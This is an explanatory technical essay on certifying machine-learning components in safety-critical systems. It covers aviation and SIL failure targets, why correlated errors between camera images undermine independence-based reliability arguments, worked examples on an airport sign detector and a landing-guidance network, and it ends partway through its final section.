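# Why machine-learning components struggle at the core of safety-critical systems

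## Safety targets, error rates and the assumption of independence

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, train protection, reactor shutdown systems and the software that steers a driverless car. For decades such systems ran on hardware and on programs that people wrote line by line. After 2012, when a neural network beat all earlier methods at recognising objects in photographs, engineers also began to build them with learned components. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing around that part. A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical parameters until the component labels most of a large set of example images correctly, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

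A good learned component may be wrong on one image in twenty, or one in a thousand, while the flight controls of an airliner are allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. Many proposals for closing this gap rely on the argument that the system fails only if several errors coincide, say on ten successive images or in three parallel subsystems. The probability of the coincidence is then calculated as the product of the individual error probabilities, which shrinks quickly as more errors are required. This calculation is valid only if the errors are independent, and those of learned components may often not be.

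### How engineers set a safety target

Every system carries some risk, so engineers need to decide how much is acceptable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe once its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level depends on the context, and the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than airline passengers do now. It can also be very low. By the National Academies' figures for 2022, a person could take a commercial jet flight every day for roughly 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

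In aviation the targets follow from severity. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), publishes guidance on how a manufacturer can show that the systems of a large airplane are safe enough. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), failure conditions fall into five classes:

- no safety effect, such as an inconvenience to passengers;
- minor, where the crew can easily cope;
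- major, with a significant loss of safety margin and possibly injuries;
- hazardous, where the crew may no longer manage or a few people may die;
- catastrophic, with several deaths and usually the loss of the airplane.

Failures in more severe classes must be rarer. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen even once in the whole service life of all airplanes of that type.

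*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms and institutes, gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the limit for losing a function such as flight control on a large transport aircraft. That is an average of one loss in a billion hours, which a single aircraft would take about 114,000 years of continuous flight to reach. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from an overall aim of less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming that a large aircraft has a hundred different failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

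The probability per flight hour is an average. According to the FAA, manufacturers normally calculate it by dividing the probability of the failure on a typical flight by the length of that flight in hours. Under a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a function needed only once in a two-hour flight, such as at landing, is therefore allowed a failure probability of up to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing.

Besides meeting the numerical target, designers must assume that any single element will fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the result is not catastrophic. Even a very reliable part therefore needs a backup if its failure would otherwise be catastrophic.

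Other industries use safety integrity levels (SILs), from the international standard IEC 61508, which run from SIL 1, the least critical, to SIL 4. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) list the limits as failures per hour for functions in continuous use, and as the probability of failure per demand for functions needed only occasionally. A demand is one occasion on which the function is needed. SIL 1 allows 10⁻¹ failures per demand or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Both limits fall by a factor of ten at each level, reaching 10⁻⁴ per demand or 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4. For road vehicles, Goldman and Tsotsos give a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour.

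### Why ordinary software has no failure probability

Numerical safety targets suit hardware because it fails at random, as when a relay wears out or a stray particle flips a bit in a memory chip. Engineers can test a thousand specimens, count the failures and use the failure rate in their calculations.

A program does not wear out. Given the same input in the same state, it returns the same output, so any mistake in it has been there from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Engineers call such errors systematic, and only a change to the design removes them. Counting failures across a thousand copies would be pointless, because every copy contains the same mistake. Delseny and colleagues point out that the car standard ISO 26262 covers both random and systematic errors for hardware, but only systematic errors for software.

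For software, then, regulators ask how carefully the developers worked. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning all the planned work that gives confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. In aviation the levels run from E to A, depending on how severe the failure would be. Replying to an objection from Airbus, the European regulator, EASA, explained that for development errors "extremely improbable" translates into a degree of confidence in the development process, for example Level A. A Level A program therefore comes with evidence that its makers followed the strictest rules available, rather than a measured failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

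Cars have a similar scheme, the automotive safety integrity levels A to D, which *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains in detail. For software at level D, ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, while at levels A and B it makes no recommendation for or against it.

All this assumes a complete specification that people can check each stage of the work against. A learned component has a set of training examples instead, and examples never cover everything. It also makes some errors even when its developers have done everything right. Salay and colleagues conclude that engineers must assume it will sometimes fail, and that even the estimated failure rate has only a statistical guarantee. Stricter procedures do little to reduce these errors, because they don't come from developers' mistakes. Delseny and colleagues therefore propose writing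 an acceptable error rate into the specification of a learned component, as engineers already do for hardware.

### Where the chance comes from

A trained network's failure probability comes from the randomness of its inputs. Once its parameters are fixed, the network itself is as deterministic as any other program, so if it misclassifies an image once, it will misclassify that image every time. Delseny and colleagues call learned software inherently stochastic, which is a loose description of a fixed network, but their formal definition of statistical risk is exact. It is the model's average error over inputs drawn at random from some distribution.

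The per-input error rate is the probability that the component is wrong on a single input. To calculate it exactly for the network, engineers would have to list every image the camera might deliver, with the probability of each, and add up the probabilities of those the network gets wrong. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a conservative lower bound of 10⁴⁰⁰ for the number of different photographs of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, which is far too many to list, so engineers have to estimate the rate from a sample.

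The error rate therefore depends on the operating conditions as well as the network. Moving the same network from a sunny airport to a foggy one changes the probabilities of the images, and with them the error rate, even though the parameters stay the same. An accuracy figure means little without the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

An ordinary program with an undiscovered bug also has a failure probability in this sense. The two kinds of software therefore differ less in principle than Delseny and colleagues suggest, but they still differ greatly in practice. Programmers who find a bug can usually fix it, whereas retraining a network on one image it got wrong leaves many others that it still gets wrong, and may create new ones.

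### The gap, and its units

The National Academies committee describes the distance between the two fields with a pair of numbers. On ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent. Critical subsystems have to reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge" by statistical learning alone. Its chair, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, made the same comparison in a webinar that Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports: people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". (In the committee's text the target appears as 99.99999999 percent, which has one nine too many and would be 10⁻¹⁰.)

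Better networks narrow this gap less than one might hope. Goldman and Tsotsos put the accuracy of the best ImageNet classifiers at about 99 percent, which is still one error in a hundred, even when a correct label anywhere among the network's five best guesses counts as a success. In Finding 3-1, the National Academies committee attributes errors to incomplete sensing, since a camera cannot record what stands behind a parked van, and to the statistical nature of the components. Finding 3-8 is more worrying for a safety engineer. The committee writes there that current components fall short because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and that they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. Training minimises the average error, and a network can lower its average by doing well on common scenes at the expense of uncommon ones. Thomas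 Dietterich, another member of the committee, told the webinar that machine learning has generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

However, five percent is a share of images, while 10⁻⁹ is a number of failures per hour, so the two cannot be properly compared without knowing how many images or demands the system handles in an hour.

Delseny and colleagues show the simplest conversion. Take a component that fails to recognise one obstacle in a thousand, an error rate of 10⁻³. In a city a car meets perhaps one obstacle a minute, so

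60 obstacles per hour × 10⁻³ = 0.06 failures per hour,

or one failure in about 17 hours of driving. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same component fails 0.001 times an hour. The component has not improved between the two places. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour in the city, it could miss only about one obstacle in six billion.

That calculation is based on obstacles, but a camera delivers images. At 30 images a second, it produces 108,000 an hour, and an error rate of 5 percent means that 5,400 of them are misread. Not every error leads to an accident. Many concern things far from the car's path. Others are false alarms, and Delseny and colleagues rate needless hard braking as much less harmful than a miss, meaning a failure to detect something that is present. A pedestrian who is in view for three seconds also appears in 90 images, so missing her in one of them may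 not matter.

Converting the error rate per image into failures per hour takes two steps. The first step converts it into a probability of failure per demand, which depends on how the errors are distributed among the images. The second step multiplies that probability by the number of demands per hour.

It also depends on whether anything else can catch the component's errors. Delseny and colleagues distinguish models whose error rate is far above the acceptable risk from those whose error rate is similar or lower. In the first case, they consider stricter software engineering irrelevant, and the system needs an independent means of catching the model's errors, such as a second sensor or a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the component during operation and hands over to a backup. A core component is one whose error leads to the hazard because it has no such barrier. Its safety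 argument therefore depends entirely on the first conversion.

### Independence in time and between channels

A component's errors are temporally independent if an error on one input does not change the probability of an error on the next. If its error rate is e, the probability that it is wrong on n successive inputs is then eⁿ.

Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of two in a row is 0.0025, and of nine in a row about 2 × 10⁻¹². Nine images take three tenths of a second. If the system encounters one pedestrian a minute and fails only when it misses the pedestrian in all nine images, its failure rate is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The argument is attractive because it brings an ordinary ImageNet-grade error rate within the standard for airliners without any change to the network.

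Without the assumption of independence, the probability of nine misses in a row is the probability of the first miss times the probability of each later miss given all the misses before it. Suppose that after one miss the next image is also a miss nine times out of ten, which is plausible when the two images show the same person in the same light a thirtieth of a second apart. Nine misses in a row then have a probability of 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or about 2 percent, which is roughly ten billion times the estimate that assumed independence.

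In a second example, one pedestrian in a thousand looks so unusual that the network misses that person in every image, while it misses the other pedestrians independently in about 4.9 percent of images. The overall error rate is still 5 percent, and a test on unrelated single photographs could not distinguish this network from one with fully independent errors. But the failure rate in the city is again 0.06 per hour, whether the car takes nine images or nine thousand, because more images help only with errors that vary from image to image.

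The other kind of independence is between channels, which are subsystems that perform the same function in parallel. Two channels fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail on the same demand is then the product of their individual failure probabilities. If independent channels each fail once in a thousand demands and one working channel is enough, the system's failure probability per demand is 10⁻⁶ with two channels and 10⁻⁹ with three. A system that takes a majority vote among three channels fails when at least two of them fail, so its failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

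A common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several channels fail together, limits how much redundancy can reduce the failure rate. Suppose each channel fails once in a thousand demands, and one percent of those failures come from a cause that affects all channels, such as low sun or a shared gap in training data. That cause alone contributes 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Two channels then reach about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, instead of the 10⁻⁶ expected if they failed independently. A third channel lowers the total to about 10⁻⁵, and a fourth or fifth barely reduces it further.

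Safety engineers have long known that failures can share a common cause, and the FAA's definitions reflect this. The FAA defines redundancy as the presence of more than one *independent* means of performing a function, and it treats any set of failures that can't be shown to be independent as a single failure. Because no single failure may be catastrophic, the burden of proving independence falls on the manufacturer. If the manufacturer can't show that three networks fail independently, their joint failure counts as a single failure. If that failure would be catastrophic, the design breaks the rule, however small the product of the networks' error rates.

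It is less clear how to prove that channels with learned components fail independently. Delseny and colleagues list ways to make channels differ: different training data, model types, software frameworks, sensors or hardware. They regard estimating how far such differences prevent common failures as an open challenge, partly because engineers tend to use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well, which makes a truly different second channel hard to find.

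### What failure-free tests can support

An alternative to multiplying error rates is to test the complete system until the results show that it meets the safety target. The amount of testing required can be estimated with a short statistical calculation.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each demand, independently. The probability that it gets through n demands without any failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence choose n so large that a system with failure probability p would pass only one time in twenty:

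(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So about 3/p independent demands without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is below p. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/p. For rates per hour the same rule holds with hours in place of demands. Applied to the limits that Goldman and Tsotsos list, it gives:

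| Target | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | – | – | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A long test programme could verify the rates in the left half of the table, but not most of those in the right half. For the bottom row, a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need to fly for a thousand years without a failure. The system also couldn't change during that time, because a retrained network counts as a new one and its testing would have to start again.

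The demands in a test must also be independent. Three thousand images take 100 seconds to record, and a component that gets all of them right on one approach to one runway has met only one demand. To show a failure probability below 10⁻³ per approach, it must succeed on 3,000 separate approaches that resemble those it will meet in service. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that image collections satisfy this last condition, because people gather them by convenience or by quota rather than at random. They cite classifiers that did much worse on new test images collected by the same procedure as the old ones. They allow exceptions, such as a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year and can treat them as a random sample of its own future images. A railway or an airport that recorded every passage might be able to do the same. Generalisation bounds, which are theorems that limit how far the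 error on new data can exceed the error on a sample, also assume that the sample is random.

Engineers keep multiplying failure probabilities because testing a complete system directly takes so many demands. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand for the complete system takes three billion demands, while supporting 10⁻³ for each of three channels takes only 3,000 demands per channel. If the channels are independent, multiplying their failure probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ without further testing, although the confidence that all three limits hold can fall to about 86 percent if the channels are tested separately. But these short tests cannot show that the channels are independent. To confirm directly that even two of them fail together less than once in a million demands, testers would have to run both on the same three million demands.

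## The airport sign detector: when successive images fail together

An aircraft that taxis past a No Entry sign can end up on a taxiway meant for traffic in the other direction, or on a road that crosses the airfield. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) examines a system meant to prevent this. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for the sign, and if it detects one, the system alerts the crew or applies the brakes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the same design to calculate how often the network may miss the sign in a single image if the system is to meet its safety target.

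He calculates that the detector can be allowed to fail on one image in ten, which seems an easy requirement for a modern network to meet. His calculation treats twelve successive images as independent, and he acknowledges that they are not.

### Twelve images for one decision

The system has to detect the sign early enough for the aircraft to stop, and Pai lists the figures that set the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The design uses 12 images for each decision, so on these figures the network processes about ten images a second, and the aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between images.

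For each image, the network reports either a detection or nothing. A simple program counts the detections among the 12 images and confirms the sign if there are at least six, in any order, so the system tolerates six misses and fails at the seventh. Each approach to a sign is one demand, and the learned component includes both the network and the counting program.

The safety target is mild by aviation standards. Pilots look out for signs themselves, and Pai considers only the alert, which helps a crew that is distracted. Because the pilot stands behind it, this is not a core component. Losing the alert counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Dmitriev and colleagues gave missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. They assumed two No Entry signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each sign. (Pai states this as a limit per taxi operation, which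 is the same thing if the aircraft passes one such sign each time it taxis.)

Pai also corrected the fault tree, the diagram that traces a dangerous event back to its possible causes. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai points out that an alert can also be missing while every part of the system is working, because the network did not detect the sign. The crew would then have no indication in the cockpit that anything was wrong.

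### The calculation with independent images

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. With temporal independence, the number of misses in 12 images follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k misses is

C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are the misses. The system fails if there are seven or more. For p = 0.1 the terms are:

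| Misses | Ways to arrange them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 220 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is a quarter of the target. Pai also solves the equation for the miss rate and finds that 12.4 percent would just meet the target. He sets the requirement at 10 percent, which leaves some margin.

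The highest tolerable miss rate also depends on how many detections are required. It falls to about 8 percent with seven detections instead of six, and rises to about 17 percent with five. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and a miss rate of up to 19 percent, using a Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare. Pai considers the justification for these choices weak. With five detections and a 19 percent miss rate, the binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

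An error of a factor of two is small compared with what happens once the images are no longer independent.

### The calculation without independence

Suppose the network misses 5 percent of images in dry weather and 15 percent in rain, and half of all approaches are in rain. The average miss rate is still 10 percent, and the misses within each approach are still independent. The system fails on 5 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches in dry weather and 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ in rain. The average is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which already exceeds the target. Tripling the miss rate makes failure more than a thousand times as likely, so the rainy approaches raise the average far more than the dry ones lower it.

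Any variation in the miss rate between approaches raises the failure probability above the binomial result of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, as long as the average miss rate stays at 10 percent and the images within an approach are otherwise independent.

The beta-binomial model replaces the two kinds of weather with a continuous range. Each approach has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average miss rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two images of the same approach is 1/(α + β + 1). An average of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1 give α = 0.9 and β = 8.1. The probability of exactly k misses is then

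C(12, k) × B(k + α, 12 − k + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software provides.

If the network has missed the sign in m of the first j images, the model gives a probability of (0.9 + m)/(9 + j) that it misses the next one. That probability is 10 percent for the first image (0.9/9), 19 percent after one miss (1.9/10), and 46 percent after six misses in a row (6.9/15). It rises because each miss is evidence that the network tends to miss the sign on this approach.

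Seven misses then have a probability of 0.0051, eight 0.0021, nine 0.0007 and ten or more 0.0003. The sum is 0.0081, about 40 times the target and 160 times the binomial result. The same calculation for other correlations, always with an average miss rate of 10 percent, gives:

| Correlation between images | Chance of a miss after one miss | Failures per approach | Compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
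| 0 | 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 times |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 times |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.0022 | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.0081 | 41 times |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.073 | 360 times |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 500 times |

In the last row, all 12 images succeed or fail together, so the other eleven add nothing to the first. The second row is more worrying for a designer, because a correlation of only about 0.011 is enough to bring the failure probability up to the target limit. At that correlation, one miss raises the chance of another from 10 percent to just 11. Anyone relying on the binomial formula would need to show that the correlation is below that, and Pai gives no measured value for it.

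Measuring the correlation between images would not be enough either. Suppose that the network misses the sign in every image on one approach in 1,000, perhaps because snow covers half of it, and misses each image independently with a probability of 9.9 percent on all the others. The average miss rate is again 10 percent, but the failure probability is now slightly above 0.001, five times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the one bad approach in 1,000. The correlation between images is only 0.009, which would have passed in the table above. A correlation summarizes all the images, so it can be low even when the network misses every image on a few approaches. If the remaining approaches behave as the binomial model predicts, the target allows about one such approach in 6,700.

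Designers could respond by requiring fewer detections. In the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.1, confirming the sign after two detections instead of six would reduce the failure probability to 5 × 10⁻⁵, but it would also cause more false alarms. If the network wrongly detects a sign in one image in a hundred, and these errors are independent, at least two of 12 images will contain one about 0.6 percent of the time, or roughly one false alarm every three minutes of taxiing. With six detections required, such false alarms would practically never happen. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and says that this makes his requirements too optimistic. A lower threshold also wouldn't help on an approach where the network never detects the sign.

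### Why neighbouring images fail together

Pai explains that the network's output depends only on the current image, so one miss can't cause the next. Something in the images themselves must make the misses cluster.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier system, specifies images covering three American airports, four kinds of weather (fair, rain, snow and fog), four times of day, and several ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset from the sign. Over 1.2 seconds, the airport, weather and time of day stay the same, and the camera moves only slightly. If a network performs badly in snow at dusk, an approach in those conditions will therefore give it 12 difficult images in a row. The specified times of day do not include night, so a miss rate measured on such images would not show how often the network misses signs in the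 dark.

In that earlier system, a second network ran alongside the first. It had a different architecture and was trained on images from a different flight simulator. A monitor compared the two networks' outputs and suppressed the result unless they agreed on the type of sign and roughly on its position. This protects the crew from wrong information but does not help with missed signs, because both networks now have to find a sign before the system reports it.

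Researchers had found the same clustering in ordinary programs long before neural networks were used on aircraft. In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) studied the regions of the input space where certain experimental programs failed. The input space is the set of all possible inputs to a program, pictured as points in a space with one dimension for each input variable. Neighboring inputs that trigger a failure form a failure region. Once a system whose inputs change slowly enters such a region, it will stay there for a while.

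Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, showed how similarity between successive inputs affects failure statistics. He used two programs written to decide when a nuclear reactor should shut down, and the faults found in them during development. With completely random inputs, the time until the next failure was what a constant failure probability would predict. But temperatures and pressures in a real reactor change little from one cycle of the program to the next, so Bishop also tested inputs that drifted in small random steps.

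The average failure rate remained almost the same, but the pattern of failures changed completely. Another failure was likely just after the last one, and became less likely the longer the program ran without failing. Bishop plotted two-dimensional slices of the failure regions and found that all 30 faults occupied connected regions, which he called blobs, though they were often angular and elongated. When a program has just recovered from a failure, its input is still close to the edge of a blob and may easily move back in.

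Bishop's calculation also shows why an average error rate is a poor guide to clustering. If the inputs move through the space in small steps and those steps are halved, the program takes twice as many cycles to cross a blob and twice as many to reach the next one. It spends the same share of its time failing, but each run of failures is twice as long. A faster camera therefore helps the sign detector less than it seems to. Taking twenty images a second instead of ten would give 24 images per decision, and the failure probability would be far smaller if the images failed independently. But the aircraft would still travel the same 19 metres past the same sign, and any stretch over which the network fails would contain twice as many images.

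This result may not carry over to neural networks. Bishop noted that his application was fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones, of the kind that testing removes early. His programs also had only a handful of inputs, while an image has one for every pixel. A network may fail on scattered images as well as on connected groups of images. Counting over 12 images works well against the scattered misses.

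Ammann and Knight based a method they called data diversity on the existence of failure regions. When a program fails on an input, the system expresses the same input in a slightly different form and runs the program again, in the hope that the new version lies outside the failure region. Taking 12 images of a sign is a natural form of this, because the camera moves 1.5 metres between images and gives the network another view of the same sign. This helps only if 1.5 metres is enough to leave the region in which the network fails. It may be enough if the sign was hidden behind the wing of a parked aircraft, but it certainly isn't in fog. Spreading the images further apart would help more, but after allowing for reaction and braking, only 19 metres remain in which to take them.

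The sign detector also resembles a kind of system that reliability engineers were modelling in the 1990s. In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues observed that equipment controlled by a repeatedly run program can usually tolerate a short burst of errors. Failure must therefore be defined over several successive runs, just as it takes seven misses for the detector to fail. The chance of failure then depends heavily on the correlation between runs, which determines how often errors arrive in bursts. They expected this correlation to be positive, because physical quantities follow a continuous path through the input space. In *Modelling correlation among successive imputs in software dependability analyses*, Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994) called the assumption that successive runs are independent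 "often false" and attributed its popularity to the need for tractable mathematics and a lack of experimental data.

The assumption was still in use six years later, when Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Failure correlation in software reliability models*, described it as perhaps the most stringent restriction in most software reliability models and complained that much of the literature did not seriously address it.

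### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai acknowledges that the camera's images form a correlated time series, so the network's answers are not independent and the condition for the binomial model is not met. He defends the model by saying he uses it only to set requirements. He treats verifying that a finished system meets them as a separate task, for which he insists that testers must use realistic sequences of images and may not assume independence.

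This has some merit. Engineers have to give the people who train the network a miss rate to aim for before there is a network whose correlations they could measure. The number also helps rule out networks. Variation between approaches can only increase the failure probability, so a network that misses more than 12.4 percent of images on average will fail the target unless missing one image makes it less likely to miss others, which is hard to imagine when a camera is moving steadily towards a sign.

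But Pai goes further, arguing that random behaviour lies between the ideal case, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is consistently wrong. He therefore concludes that the requirements, which he calls the tolerable worst case, meet the target "by construction", and that any network shown to satisfy them will meet it too.

The argument does not work for the requirement on single images. A network that misses every image on one approach in ten, and none on the other nine, has a miss rate of 10 percent. It meets the requirement but fails on 10 percent of approaches, 500 times the target. Random behaviour lies between perfection and constant failure, but those two cases have different miss rates. Among networks that all miss 10 percent of images, independent misses are close to the best case.

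Pai has a further requirement, but it does not close the gap. It limits the proportion of missed images per decision to 0.187, which he gets by adding one standard deviation to the mean of the binomial distribution. For 12 images, that allows at most two misses. If the limit applied to every approach, the system would confirm every sign, since it tolerates six misses. But the limit can't apply to every approach, because even a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 10 percent would have three or more misses on 11 percent of approaches. If the limit applies only on average, any network with a miss rate of 10 percent satisfies it, including the one that fails on every tenth approach.

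Pai also lists the requirement that the probability of not confirming a sign stay below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Meeting this requirement does secure the target, because it is the target itself, and testers have to check it directly. Pai says they must use correlated data to do this, but doesn't say how many approaches it would take.

For 95 percent confidence, the rule for failure-free tests requires 3/(2 × 10⁻⁴), or about 15,000, approaches without an unconfirmed sign. One failure raises the requirement to nearly 24,000 approaches. Pai's estimate of about 26,400 independent test images applies only to the average miss rate per image.

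For an alert of minor severity, collecting 15,000 approaches is feasible. At two signs per flight, that takes 7,500 flights, which an airline could complete in about three months with 20 equipped aircraft each making four flights a day. But those aircraft would mostly pass the same signs at the same few airports in a single season. It would be better to spread the approaches over a year and many airports, and to record how many of the 12 images were misses for each approach.

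Such a record would reveal some problems early. With a correlation of 0.1, the system would fail about eight times in the first 1,000 approaches, whereas the binomial formula predicts one failure in 20,000 approaches. Rare conditions that spoil a whole approach are much harder to find. If they occur on average once in 1,000 approaches, there is a 37 percent chance that the first 1,000 contain none.

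Even a good system can easily fail the test. If the images were independent and the miss rate were 10 percent, the failure probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the system would have only a 47 percent chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure. To be reasonably sure of passing, the designers would have to aim well below the miss rate that Pai's method allows.

Correlation can weaken the test as well. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) studied how much confidence an assessor can draw from successful runs that may not be independent. In their model, the probability that a system fails on any given run is unknown, as is the probability that it fails again right after a failure. They find that assuming independence sometimes gives a cautious estimate and sometimes one that is too optimistic. In some scenarios, an assessor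 should even have less confidence after a test without failures than after one with a few. A possible explanation is that isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster, while an unbroken run of successes could also mean that the system has not yet met the conditions that make it fail. For the sign detector, 50 approaches to one sign on the same foggy morning are closer to one independent test than to 50.

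The number of test approaches needed depends on what happens when the system misses a sign. Dmitriev and colleagues (2023) distinguished three uses for their classifier: showing signs to the pilots, warning them or braking in a dangerous situation, and guiding an aircraft that taxis by itself. They assigned the last use to one of the two strictest levels of development assurance, depending on the type of aircraft. In that use, the network would become a core component, with no pilot to back it up. If a missed sign then counted as a catastrophic failure, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would allow at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per sign, again assuming four-hour flights with two signs each. The failure-free test would grow from 15,000 approaches to 1.5 billion.

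## The landing-guidance network: what statistical guarantees deliver

Generalisation bounds use a network's error rate on a sample of images to set an upper limit on its error rate on new ones, so they seem to remove the need for tests of more than a billion landing approaches. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined how such guarantees might help neural networks gain approval for use on aircraft. The main example in their first joint report, published in 2020, was a camera system that guides small aeroplanes to a runway.

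The bounds work well for error rates of a few percent. For the rates required of critical aviation functions, the simplest bound needs far more data than counting failures does. Both methods are valid only if the test images are independent and resemble those the system will encounter in service.

### The system and its failures

The second report from EASA and Daedalean's CoDANN project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), dates from 2021 and was reissued with an appendix on graphics processors. It uses a different example, a system that spots other aircraft. In a third project, Daedalean and the FAA returned to the landing system and tested it in flight. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and the results.

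The system has one forward-facing camera and works by day, in good visibility, on hard-surface runways. One neural network finds the runway in the image, and a tracking program follows it from image to image. A second network receives the part of the image that contains the runway and estimates six numbers describing the runway's outline. Conventional software converts these into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the result over time and calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. A separate function checks whether the images resemble those the networks were trained on.

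The consequences of a failure depend on who is flying. Balduzzi and colleagues classify the main ones for two uses:

| Failure, without a warning | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection lost | minor | minor |
| Guidance lost | minor | hazardous |
| Guidance wrong | major | catastrophic |

A pilot can see the runway and will eventually notice bad guidance, but an autonomous aircraft could follow it into the ground. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore require an independent monitor or cross-check for autonomous landing. Without one, the networks would be core components, and wrong guidance could occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour.

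### From single images to a system failure

The safety argument has three stages. First, learning theory gives an upper bound on the networks' average error on single images. Second, tracking and smoothing combine many images into one estimate. Third, a fault tree shows which combinations of errors make the system fail. The requirements at this last stage apply to periods of time rather than single images. One limits the probability that the system fails to detect a visible runway for more than a given number of seconds.

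A single miss does little harm because the system extrapolates the aircraft's position for a short time. If the misses continue, the guidance stops, so the fault tree for lost guidance lists "consecutive" misses by the network as one cause. As with the sign detector, the probability of consecutive misses depends on how much one miss raises the chance of the next.

Here, Balduzzi and colleagues studied how the errors change over time instead of assuming they were independent. They calculated the errors' integrated autocorrelation time, which is roughly the number of successive images that carry as much information as one independent image. However, the learning theory in the first stage requires developers to draw the training, validation and test images independently from the distribution of images in service, and successive images of a landing video are not independent.

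The second network shows why this matters, because its answers are measurements and its errors vary in size. It is an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined. It supplies an uncertainty with each estimate so that the smoothing software can give less certain estimates less weight. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each error by the stated uncertainty and compared the results with a normal distribution. The fit was good overall, with two exceptions.

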